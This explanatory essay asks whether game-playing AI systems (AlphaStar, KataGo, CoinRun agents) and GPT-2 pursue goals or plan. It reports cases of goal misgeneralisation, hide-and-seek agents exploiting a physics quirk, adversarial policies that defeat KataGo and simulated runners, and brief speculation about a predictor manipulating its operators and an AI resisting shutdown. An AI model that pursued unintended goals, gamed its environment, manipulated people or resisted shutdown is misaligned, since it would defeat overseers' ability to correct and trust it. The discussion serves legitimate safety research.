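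The team also trained networks to find weaknesses. Its *league* had twelve learning networks: three main agents, one for each race, and nine *exploiters*. Three exploiters trained mainly against the current main agents. Once such an exploiter beat all three in more than 70% of games, or reached a time limit, the program saved a frozen copy as a future opponent and reset the exploiter to the imitation network. The other six were trained to find strategies that would beat the whole league. Over 44 days, the league accumulated almost 900 frozen players. In the smaller experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

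Suppose an exploiter discovers an early attack that the main agents cannot stop. Because they lose, the matchmaking rule makes them face that exploiter more often, and training strengthens whatever responses happen to win. Afterwards, a main agent may defend as well as a player who foresaw the attack, even if it never worked out why the defence was necessary.

### What AlphaStar won, and under what conditions

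| Date | Opponent | Conditions | AlphaStar's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Dario "TLO" Wünsch | Protoss only, one map, no camera limit; not TLO's usual race | Won 5–0 |
| December 2018 | Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz | The same, but MaNa's usual race | Won 5–0 |
| January 2019 | MaNa | Prototype that had to move a camera, after seven days of training | Lost the only game |
| Summer 2019 | Ranked players in Europe | All races, four maps, camera, at most 22 actions per five seconds | Won 61 of 90 games |
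| After the October 2019 paper | Serral, the 2018 world champion | Exhibition games; three as Protoss, one as Terran, one as Zerg | Won 4–1 |

DeepMind reported that in the December matches AlphaStar used a wide variety of units and builds against TLO, and MaNa was impressed to see different strategies in almost every game. But much of this variety came from switching networks between games. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, points out that TLO and MaNa faced eleven different agents between them, including the one in January, and that training had rewarded each agent for using particular units.

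Korzekwa's study of the replays suggests that speed mattered a great deal in AlphaStar's December wins, which DeepMind attributed to better decisions rather than faster control. In its second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute to MaNa's 270, but many of MaNa's fastest actions were repeated key presses that changed nothing. AlphaStar's bursts of speed came in combat. In every win over MaNa, it reached at least about 500 actions per minute for five seconds of fighting, whereas Korzekwa found no professional who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 in combat.

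MaNa won the January game by exploiting AlphaStar's poor management of its units. Korzekwa thought the main reasons AlphaStar lost were probably the new camera and the short training. In DeepMind's internal games, agents with about this much training had lost 94% of the time to the agents that beat MaNa in earlier matches. But the agents that beat him may have had the same weakness, and MaNa may have needed a few games to find it.

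The version that played on the public server in the summer faced much stricter limits. It won 25 of 30 games as Protoss and 18 of 30 with each of the other races, which put all three networks in Grandmaster, the top league. People had to opt in to the experiment but did not know when they were playing AlphaStar. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, some players identified its accounts because three had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. DeepMind then began switching accounts to hide it again.

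Even under these limits, AlphaStar had some advantage in control. Liu's *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (2021) examined the 90 replays of the final version and found that its Protoss network spent fewer of its actions moving the camera than its opponents did, which left it with 58% more useful actions per minute for everything else. It also never clicked on the wrong unit in a crowded fight. But AlphaStar did not depend on speed alone. In the smaller experiment, halving the permitted rate of actions hardly changed its rating, and removing the limit lowered it. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster agents may have spent more effort perfecting unit control and less on learning diverse strategies.

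Korzekwa concluded that either AI can plan far ahead and develop sound tactics, or playing StarCraft at a high level requires less of this than people had assumed.

### Orthonormal's critique

In *AlphaStar*, a November 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous author orthonormal argued that the system was close to a collection of rehearsed openings. Orthonormal had followed the summer's games and thought AlphaStar was a real advance, because it had learned useful concepts, such as staying out of a particular unit's range, and not just where to click. But it had only a few solid builds for each race, which it executed superbly and seldom changed in response to the opponent.

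Orthonormal blamed how the league handled counter-strategies. A person might reason that if they do X, the opponent could answer with Y, so they should do X′. In the league, some agents play X until others learn Y, and training then replaces X with X′. If no agent discovers Y, the main agents have no answer ready when a human tries it. Orthonormal thought that covering as many strategies as people do would take more computing power than even DeepMind could afford.

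The critique also offered an explanation for AlphaStar's weakness as Zerg, a race that depends heavily on scouting and reacting. The league's Zerg agents had settled on early attacks, so its Terran and Protoss agents never practised against a good late-game Zerg and should have done worse against human Zerg players. The results reported by Vinyals and colleagues support only part of this. Zerg was AlphaStar's weakest race, rated 440 points below its Protoss. But its Terran and Protoss together won 20 of 27 games against Zerg and 23 of 33 against the other races. Against Zerg, after allowing for the strength of the opponents, Terran did slightly worse than usual and Protoss did slightly better. These samples are small, and many of the Zerg opponents may have lost before the late game began.

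The Serral games show the predicted weakness more clearly. In an update, orthonormal described a game in which AlphaStar, playing Terran, built units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack. Serral survived into the late game and destroyed AlphaStar's armies with stronger units, but AlphaStar kept building the same units until it lost. Orthonormal also withdrew an earlier suggestion that DeepMind had given up on beating the best players. Another commenter thought AlphaStar's 4–1 win overstated its strength, since Serral had played without a warm-up or his own equipment. A streamer at the same event beat AlphaStar 7–3 under similar conditions and had largely worked out how it played by the end.

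A small repertoire is weak evidence against strategic thinking. If one opening wins more often than the others, a player who only wants to win has little reason to vary it against opponents who do not know whom they are facing. Liu found that the Zerg network used much the same plan in 93% of its games, building a second base and then attacking with a unit called the Ravager. That could have been a sensible choice, but repeating a plan after it has visibly failed is harder to explain as good strategy.

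Scouting was less of a weakness than the critique implied. One commenter initially thought that AlphaStar scouted only enemy units, not buildings, but changed their mind after watching an interview with Vinyals and TLO. The interview included a game in which AlphaStar checked for a building that unlocks stronger Zerg units, and the two men described other buildings it looked for. They also acknowledged that it was worse at scouting than at other parts of the game. Another commenter suspected that AlphaStar could not adapt its build to what it saw because it had learned its builds from people.

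Opinions also differed on whether AlphaStar's strategies were original. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional who advised DeepMind, said they were entirely its own. DeepMind gave the example of training more workers than a base seemed to need. Some fans thought this might protect a player's economy against raids and expected professionals to copy it. Two years later, a commenter reported that no professional had done so for this purpose in over 1,000 games of a leading tournament. This gives some reason to doubt that AlphaStar had discovered something professionals had missed, though they may have been too conservative to adopt it.

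### The trapped units

Orthonormal's best-known example was building placement. The positions of a player's buildings together determine how easily units can move and how well the player can defend the base. But one badly placed building rarely changes the result of a game, so good placement is hard to learn from wins and losses. A player who could work out the consequences of a placement would not need so many games to learn it.

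In one game, AlphaStar, playing Terran, trapped its new units by surrounding them with its own factories. Terran players can lift factories into the air and move them, but AlphaStar destroyed one instead, then began rebuilding it in the same place before the units had left.

Destroying the factory looks like the start of a plan to free the units, but rebuilding it defeats that plan. Separate habits would explain both actions, such as removing whatever blocks its units and replacing a missing factory. A player still trying to free the units would have waited a few seconds before rebuilding. The network's memory could in principle have held that aim, but that aim apparently did not control what AlphaStar did next.

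A commenter wondered whether the mistake came from the version trained only by imitation. That would have made it poor evidence about reinforcement learning, because an imitator copies what people usually do and has little practice at recovering from its own blunders. Another commenter matched the game to a replay labelled as coming from the middle of training, when AlphaStar had spent 27 days in the league and ranked in the top 0.5% of players. The first commenter then accepted the example, found it almost as surprising as the same mistake by the final version would have been, and expected the final version to make similar mistakes.

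Liu found comparable failures in the final version's games:

- A Zerg opponent defended with Lurkers, units that attack while invisible. AlphaStar's army advanced and retreated for several minutes, but AlphaStar never built a unit that could detect them, although it had everything it needed to do so.
- An opponent blocked an entrance with buildings. AlphaStar's units ran back and forth in front of them and did not break through.
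- AlphaStar ordered a unit that fights at close range to attack a cannon surrounded by enemy workers. The unit could not reach the cannon without killing a worker first, but AlphaStar kept repeating the order.
- A human built cannons close to AlphaStar's base, a tactic it had learned to defend against. This player protected the first cannon by placing it in a narrow space between two other buildings. AlphaStar's workers split up to attack all three, failed to destroy the cannon, and AlphaStar went on to lose.

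In each of these games, AlphaStar had the same goal as before, but its usual way of pursuing it had stopped working. A strategist could have made any one of these mistakes through ignorance, such as not knowing what makes Lurkers visible. But ignorance does not explain why AlphaStar repeated an attack that kept failing. Liu chose these cases from games that AlphaStar mostly won, so they illustrate its weaknesses but cannot be used to estimate how often it failed.

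Liu attributed the failures to AlphaStar's lack of a search program like AlphaGo's, which perhaps led it to give more weight to immediate results than to future ones. The failures are not enough to establish this. A network can learn to plan without a search program, and AlphaStar's training rewarded only the final result and following human builds, without discounting later rewards. AlphaStar may have failed to plan in these situations because training gave it little reason to, not because its design made planning impossible.

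Vinyals and colleagues found some evidence that the league produced more than a set of memorised counters. They kept 17 strategies out of the league, including an early cannon attack, and trained separate agents to follow them. The main agents did better against these opponents as training went on. But the strategies came from human play, which the main agents had also learned from, so the test shows that AlphaStar could cope with unfamiliar opponents whose ideas were fairly familiar. Dave Churchill, a researcher who has studied StarCraft programs, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

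### Could such a network reason about causes?

Orthonormal claims more broadly that known forms of reinforcement learning can only match the moves of someone who reasons about causes, without doing the reasoning. This claim can be tested only in situations that the policy's training did not cover but where a reasoner could still work out what to do.

AlphaStar controlled its armies superbly in arrangements it had never met exactly, much as Go networks play well without search in unfamiliar positions. This is evidence against a lookup table, but the sceptics did not have to claim that AlphaStar used one. A rule such as "retreat damaged units" applies to countless new battles without any reasoning about the rest of the match.

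In the comparison with Go, one participant argued that search had taught AlphaGo Zero's network to handle attacks that serious players rarely try because they are easy to refute. Another replied that the network trained only on positions from games it played, not on every position its search examined. This is correct, but the search still improved the network's choices in those positions by refuting bad moves before anyone played them. AlphaStar's exploiters served a similar purpose, but an exploiter had to learn an attack and win with it before the main agents could practise the defence.

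Nicholas, who summarized the post, agreed with the reply that causal reasoning is just another computation for a network to learn, and attributed it to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The Sokoban experiments later strongly supported this view, but they do not show whether AlphaStar had learned to plan.

In the discussion, orthonormal partly conceded the point and argued that, with existing designs, learning general causal reasoning this way would require a prohibitive amount of computation. Christiano also expected it to take a lot of computation. His best guess was that a network trained with existing methods would need between a trillion and a quadrillion parameters to compete with a human. AlphaStar had 139 million and used only 55 million during play. They still disagreed about whether larger networks and more training would be enough or researchers would need a new design.

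Another reply was that human professionals may not reason much during a match either. They have practised their openings thousands of times, and a tournament game leaves little time to invent a new one. This is a fair objection to comparisons based on a single game, but the difference between AlphaStar and human players is clearer across several games. MaNa lost five times in December and found a winning tactic in January, and the streamer improved over ten games at one event. AlphaStar's networks did not learn from their matches against people, so its approach could change only when DeepMind trained or selected another version.

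Nicholas had not watched enough games to judge how well AlphaStar reacted to its opponents, and thought the dispute showed a need for tools that reveal how such networks choose their strategies. Judging by the replays, AlphaStar probably relied mainly on practised responses for its larger strategic choices. The replays are much weaker evidence about whether it looked a few seconds ahead in battle, where its play was strongest, because practised responses would produce many of the same moves.

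Orthonormal still stood by the post after OpenAI released GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, in 2020. Orthonormal thought both systems had become much better at forming concepts without acquiring anything like a causal model, but was not confident that this assessment would still be timely a year later. A LessWrong moderator thought AlphaStar's badly placed buildings illustrated a weakness that anyone could see in GPT by playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used it.

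Despite these doubts, orthonormal did not think either system would necessarily be safe if developers scaled it up massively. The worry was *mesa-optimisation*, in which training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. This worry is hard to reconcile with the original claim about reinforcement learning, since a system cannot search for effective actions without some way to predict their effects.

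## When agents fail in unfamiliar conditions, do they lack a goal or have the wrong one?

AlphaStar's strangest mistakes, such as ordering the same impossible attack over and over, look like failures of skill. But a system can also fail in new conditions while remaining skilful. Suppose a robot learns to deliver coffee to a manager whose office is always at the north end of the building, and its owners then move it to a building where the office is elsewhere. The robot might bump into walls and spill the coffee. Or it might open doors, step around people and leave the coffee at the north end of the corridor, even though the manager's office isn't there.

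The clumsy robot resembles a bundle of heuristics and is unlikely to outwit anyone. The robot that finds the broom cupboard seems to have a goal, though not the one its owners wanted. Arguments like Bostrom's depend on an AI of the second kind, which keeps its abilities in unfamiliar conditions and uses them for an unintended end.

### When skill collapses

In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained model-free networks on 200,000 frames of the standard game and then changed the layout without any further training. One version saw only the image, while another also received labels marking the objects in it. The team compared both with its own system, the Schema Network, which learns rules about what causes what and plans backwards from a reward. The average scores were:

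| Change to the game | Model-free, image only | Model-free, objects labelled | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| One group of bricks that reappears in random places | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

Raising the paddle doesn't change how the ball bounces or what earns points, so a player that understood the game should play about as well. The Schema Network scored 36.33 on the standard layout and slightly more with the raised paddle. Kansky and colleagues give no standard score for the model-free networks, so we don't know how far those networks' scores dropped. These networks had also trained very little. Irpan (2018) reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* that a leading model-free method needed about 18 million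 frames, or 83 hours of play, to match human scores on a typical Atari game. Some of the networks' weakness may therefore have come from too little training.

Lack of practice cannot explain a similar failure in simulated robots. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) studied humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner fixed and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, with rewards based only on the result. The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without any contact.

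The team then hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its position with a fixed value. The runner now beat the strange blocker in 99% of games, although it lost to the normal blocker more often than before. It could still run well, but its reactions to the blocker's body had made it fall. A runner that chose its steps to get across the line would have little reason to react to a blocker lying on the ground. The falls are easier to explain if the runner had learned to adjust its movements to an upright opponent.

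Unfamiliar behavior alone did not make the runner lose. Blockers that moved at random or did not move at all won less than 1% of games, so the attack had to find a particular weakness. When the team retrained the runner against the strange blocker, that blocker's win rate fell to about 10%. A newly trained blocker then won at least as often as the first had, this time by lying where the runner would trip over it.

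OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment tested whether a network could reuse its skills in a new task. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each episode, giving the hiders time to prepare. Neither team earned any reward for using the objects.

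At first the hiders ran away. After about 25 million episodes, they were building forts by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. The seekers needed another 75 million episodes to learn to climb in with ramps, and 10 million episodes later the hiders were locking the ramps away at the edge of the area. The researchers expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers had learned to exploit a quirk of the simulated physics by climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the fort. The hiders responded by locking every box before building their fort.

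Each strategy took millions of games of trial and error to appear, even though it looks like an inventive answer to the one before. To find out what the network had learned, Baker and colleagues trained it on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared it with networks starting from scratch and networks previously rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek network did slightly better at three tasks: returning to its starting point after locking a box, locking boxes in an order it had to discover, and moving boxes to marked places. It did slightly worse than the networks trained to explore at remembering how many boxes had gone behind each of two walls.

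The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. The hide-and-seek network learned this slightly more slowly than a network trained from scratch, although it had practised building shelters in hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suggest that its skills were too entangled for training to reuse them separately. This is good evidence that the network had no general concept of shelter that it could apply anywhere. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the new tasks had new rewards and the tests measured only how well the network learned to earn them.

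### Does vast practice count as intelligence?

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, gave a general account of such failures in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can achieve almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. Skill at the task is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, which he defined as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new game, the one that needed ten hours of practice is more intelligent than the one that needed ten thousand. One of his examples was OpenAI Five.

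This fits the hide-and-seek experiment, and it is a reason not to treat beating a world champion as a step towards a mind that can do anything.

But the argument is about how efficiently a system learns, so it leaves open whether the system has goals. A conventional chess program learns nothing from its games and has hardly any intelligence of its own on Chollet's measure, yet it searches for checkmate in positions that nobody has seen before. Conversely, a system might learn new skills very quickly and use them only to carry out the request it had just received.

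Slow learning makes some dangers less likely. An AI system that needs vast practice would probably be bad at resisting the first serious attempt to shut it down, because it wouldn't have thousands of earlier attempts to learn from. This is less reassuring if developers can simulate the relevant situations, since the system can then practise as much as any game-playing system.

### A planner with a blind spot

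Go programs show that systems that plan can also suffer collapses of skill, which makes such collapses weaker evidence against planning. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, follows AlphaZero's basic design, so it explicitly searches for moves that lead to a win. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker also searched, but it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

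The first attacker worked only when KataGo played with little or no search. It lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The team added a rule that prevented this and trained another attacker. This one lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. When KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, it lost 97% of 1,000 games. Even with 10 million simulations, which would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games.

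The attacker was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its trick from the game records and, without help from a computer, won over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo lost because its search relied on a mistaken value estimate. For most of a typical lost game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. If the network rates positions with a doomed ring as nearly certain wins, the search won't favor moves that save the ring until it reaches the capture. More simulations let the search find the capture earlier, which explains why they helped, but they could not fully make up for the network's error.

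So a system may have a goal, plan for it, and still fail badly because it misjudges the situation. KataGo also kept losing in the same way because its network does not change during or between games. We therefore can't conclude that a fixed network doesn't plan just because it repeats a mistake from one match to the next.

KataGo's developers tried to remove the weakness. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where this kind of attack was under way. KataGo became much better at beating the original attacker, which at one point won none of 50 test games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo.

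In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might assess a group's safety by a local method that fails on large rings.

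| Defence | KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by an attacker trained against it | Account by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| Practice from ring positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| The same, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
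| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The successful attacks in the table all used rings, but the rings had different shapes and different stones inside them. Human players find these variants about equally easy to handle. The defended programs learned to beat the variants they had practised against but lost to new ones, so they had apparently not learned the simple general rule that humans use. Attacks did require more computation after the training. Another new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program when that program ran 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it ran 4,096.

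Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, it reduced the attack's probability of success from 70% to 24%. But these were recorded games, and an attacker trained against the new network might do much better. KataGo's public training run now also uses transformers, according to a September 2026 update. This change is unlikely to solve the problem by itself, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost to a ring attack.

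Another possible defence is to train against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar's league did. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that league training and a related method generally made players in a two-player task harder to exploit. But with every method, an opponent that trained against each finished player until it stopped improving still won more than half of its games.

Programs of this type also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Connect Four, which computers have solved completely, and compared its moves with a perfect player's. In 60 games of self-play, 79% of its moves matched the perfect player's choices, but every game contained at least one mismatch. The perfect player prefers quicker wins, so some mismatches may only have delayed a victory. But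 in one game they examined closely, the position swung between won, drawn and lost. When they also trained the program directly on the perfect player's choices, the match rose to 85%, but every game still contained a mismatch.

### When skill survives: CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022, first released in 2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues looked for agents that stay competent but pursue the wrong thing. Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles.

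1. The game generated many different training levels. The character always started on the left, and a coin always lay at the far right, beyond pits and monsters. The network earned a reward only for reaching the coin.
2. The network learned to complete levels it had not seen before, as long as the coin was in its usual place.
3. The researchers then moved the coin to a random place in each level and left the rest of the game unchanged.
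4. The character still jumped over the pits and avoided the monsters, but it often ran past the coin and went on to the right-hand end of the level.

The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, unlike in cases where developers reward the wrong thing, such as a boat-racing game that Irpan describes. In that game, the network earned points for power-ups as well as checkpoints, and it scored more by collecting power-ups than by finishing the race. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level, so more training on those levels could not have taught the network which goal its developers meant.

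The researchers also trained networks with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels, and varied how many. They counted how often the character died or got stuck separately from how often it reached the end without the coin. The second failure became less common as the share of levels with a randomly placed coin grew. The problem is easy to reduce once someone has noticed that the coin is always on the right, but it is harder to notice every such regularity in the training of a much more general system.

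One objection is that "run to the right" may itself be a reflex. A network that presses the right button, and jumps whenever something is in the way, would behave much the same without any goal. Langosco and colleagues used the approach of Orseau and colleagues to exclude reflexes from their definition of goal misgeneralisation. The definition requires that the system earn a low reward in the new conditions and that its behaviour there still be better explained as an agent's than as a device's. CoinRun is a borderline case by this standard, because "reach the right-hand end" is hardly simpler than "go right and jump over obstacles", and both predict nearly the same moves. Levels where the system must go left for a while to reach the right-hand end would distinguish the two explanations.

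The same paper includes a test of this kind that uses mazes. A simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still tended to go to the corner. The walls were different in each maze, so a mouse that only pushed up and to the right would soon have got stuck in a dead end. Reaching the corner often meant moving away from it first. In another game, the network earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the network kept collecting keys it had no use for.

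The simple goal "reach the corner" predicts the mouse's route through mazes it has never seen. In those mazes, the mouse is goal-directed, whether or not it plans its route.

I think these experiments support one step in the argument for danger, that competence can carry over to new conditions when the intended goal does not. They do not support the claim that a system would hide its goal. The mouse behaved well in training because the cheese was in the corner, and a single maze with the cheese somewhere else was enough to show that the mouse was heading for the corner.

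### Predicting which goal will appear

Developers would benefit if they could predict an agent's unintended goals from its training. Brown and Young (2026) investigated this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using 108 networks that learned to find objects in small mazes. Each object, such as a red cross, had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Some networks trained on one target object, and others trained on one and then a second. The researchers then placed pairs of objects in new mazes, including objects with new colours and shapes, and recorded which one each network reached first. They ran 100 episodes with each of 276 pairs.

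Nothing in training required sensible choices between these objects. To see whether the choices were consistent anyway, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each network and assumed that

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(score A − score B)</sup>)

Suppose a network gives a red cross a score of 3, a blue ring 1 and a black diamond 0. It should then choose the cross over the ring 88% of the time, the ring over the diamond 73%, and the cross over the diamond 95%. No set of scores would fit a network with circular preferences like the pizza diner's. The researchers calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the network would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct in 89.7% of cases, whereas guessing would be right about half the time.

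The networks therefore had fairly consistent preferences in conditions their training had not covered. But this is a weak form of coherence. A moth that flies more strongly towards brighter lamps also has consistent preferences between lamps. An object's shape usually mattered more to the networks than its colour, and crosses had the strongest influence, perhaps only because the networks detected them most easily. A network's ability to reach its preferred object through an unfamiliar maze is better evidence of a goal than the consistency of its preferences.

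A network's preferences also depended on its training history. Networks that trained on a second object kept a preference for features of the first, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the network's preference for it grew stronger, and the network learned less about the second object's new features. Training on the same two objects in the opposite order could therefore produce quite different preferences.

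Brown and Young used these patterns to build a model that predicts a network's choices from its training history. The model represents the network's preferences by a few numbers and simulates how training would change them. They report that it predicts choices accurately, including for kinds of training history they had not used to fit it. But the mazes are deliberately simple, and the researchers knew in advance which features might matter. For an AI trained on much of the internet and then on many different tasks, someone would first have to identify the relevant features.

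## What did GPT-2 show about intelligence without goals?

The game-playing systems all learned at least partly from the results of their own actions, whereas GPT-2 learned only from text that people had already written. GPT-2 still picked up abilities that nobody had set out to teach it. Some readers concluded that AI could become very capable without acquiring goals.

### How GPT-2 learned to predict text

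Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, describe GPT-2 as a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on about 8 million web pages. To avoid junk, the team used pages that people had linked to on the forum site Reddit, provided the link had earned at least three points from other users. The network works with *tokens*, which are common words and pieces of rarer ones, but the principle is the same for whole words. It takes in the text so far, up to 1,024 tokens, and gives a probability to everything that could come next. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce

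loss = Σ −log p(next word | the words before it)

Suppose a training text contains "The cat sat down". After "The cat", the network gives "sat" a probability of 20%, and after "The cat sat", it gives "down" 50%. Its loss on these two words is −log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ 1.61 + 0.69 = 2.30. If training raises the probability of "sat" to 40%, the loss falls to 1.61. If half of all texts that begin "The cat sat" continue with "down", the network gets the lowest average loss by giving "down" exactly 50%, so it cannot do better by favouring one continuation for its own sake.

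The training text was fixed, which matters more for agency than the formula does. If the network had given "slept" a higher probability than "sat", the next word in the text would still have been "sat", and the network would then have had to predict what follows "The cat sat". A chess program's move changes the position it has to play from, but GPT-2's predictions did not change the text it was later scored on. It could not steer a story towards clichés to make the ending easier to predict, so training never rewarded attempts to do so.

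To make GPT-2 write, a program picks a word according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Unlike in training, the network's output affects its later input, but the output is no longer scored and the network's parameters no longer change.

In the forum discussion *Implications of GPT-2*, one participant thought models like GPT-2 might lead to superintelligence that would not automatically maximise a utility function. Another imagined a network that wanted a perfect score on whatever prediction it was making. It might write something that caused people to run it many more times on the same input, with its answer scored as perfect in those extra runs. Since it could not tell the runs apart, it would expect to be in one of the extra ones. Someone replied that a network's predictions in training do not affect which text it sees next. A network that wrote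 such things would only predict less accurately, and training would correct it.

This is a good answer to the worry that the loss itself rewards manipulation, but a weaker one to the worry that training might happen to produce a network with some further aim, which is how the second participant came to see the problem. The loss gives no reason to expect such an aim, but it could not reveal one either, because a network that had the aim and still predicted accurately in training would have the same loss as a network without it.

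### Abilities nobody trained for

People do many different things on web pages, and a network that predicts their words well has to learn to do some of them. For example, Radford and colleagues found pages where writers gave a French phrase and then its English translation, and a network that can translate the phrase will predict the next words better. The team therefore tested GPT-2 on several tasks without training it for any of them, arranging the input so that the right answer was the natural continuation.

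| Task | Input | GPT-2's score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | The passage, the conversation so far and a cue for an answer | 55 out of 100 | People: 89 |
| French to English | Example translations, then a new sentence | 11.5 on a standard scale | Best system that learned without paired translations: 33.5 |
| Summarising news | An article followed by "TL;DR:" | 21.4 on a standard scale | Three random sentences from the article: 21.0 |
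| Factual questions | Example questions with answers, then a new question | 4.1% correct | Systems that look up documents: 30–50% |

GPT-2's scores on these tasks were mostly poor, and Radford and colleagues noticed that it often used shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. But they had not expected it to translate French at all, because they had deliberately removed non-English web pages, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 had also learned what usually follows "TL;DR:", and its summaries scored 6.4 points lower when the team left out that prompt.

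GPT-2 had also learned to do more than copy passages from its training text. In one test, it had to predict the last word of a passage, which people can do only if they have read a good deal of what comes before. GPT-2 got 63% right, compared with a previous record of 59% and over 95% for people. Leaving out every passage that shared a run of eight words with the training text lowered its score by only 0.3 percentage points.

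GPT-2's longer texts were less impressive. OpenAI reported in February 2019 that the samples sometimes repeated themselves or changed topic abruptly, and that it usually took a few tries to get a good one. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half were reasonable. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* discussed one of the published samples, a battle scene with characters from *The Lord of the Rings*. The sample gets the setting and style right, but it moves without explanation from the battle to two hobbits waking up somewhere else. It is also inconsistent about whether there are one or two magic rings, and it contradicts itself by placing the dwarf Gimli in the thick of the fighting and then stating that he took no part in it.

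The story was short enough to fit in GPT-2's context window, so the model still had access to the beginning as it wrote. It produced a plausible next word each time but did not keep the events consistent. Alexander compared the result to a dream, in which the brain keeps predicting without sensory input to correct it.

### What readers inferred

A machine learning researcher had told Alexander that GPT-2 was a brute-force pattern matcher that blended up the internet. In his reply, *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence*, read out on the SSC Podcast (2019), Alexander accepted the description but thought it fitted people too. He argued that a careless plagiarist copies a sentence word for word, a better one changes some of the words, and the best keeps only the idea, which nobody calls plagiarism. He put most weight on what he called GPT-2's faculties, such as counting from one to five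 or turning a phrase into its acronym, which it had developed without being taught.

He then imagined giving a predictor with almost unlimited data and computing power the statement P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science, as the start of a proof. He argued that to predict proofs well enough, it would need a model equivalent to mathematics itself, or to the minds of mathematicians. It could then write the proof one step at a time, the way GPT-2 writes fan fiction.

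If Alexander was right, a system could be extremely intelligent without wanting anything, since it would only be continuing a text. But his example does not show that it could be intelligent without planning. The steps of a proof have to lead to the conclusion, so a network that predicts a good mathematician's next step may have to work out where the alternatives lead.

Sarah Constantin was struck by how little thought fluent writing seems to need. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, she wrote that GPT-2's samples looked normal to her when she skimmed them but made little sense when she concentrated. In a sample about the discovery of unicorns, the animals have one horn and, a sentence later, four. She quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who thought most of his students learned word associations rather than how the concepts fit together, and so gave wrong answers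 whenever those associations were misleading. Constantin concluded that GPT-2 could pass for human with readers who weren't concentrating, but that machine learning still generally couldn't do deliberate reasoning.

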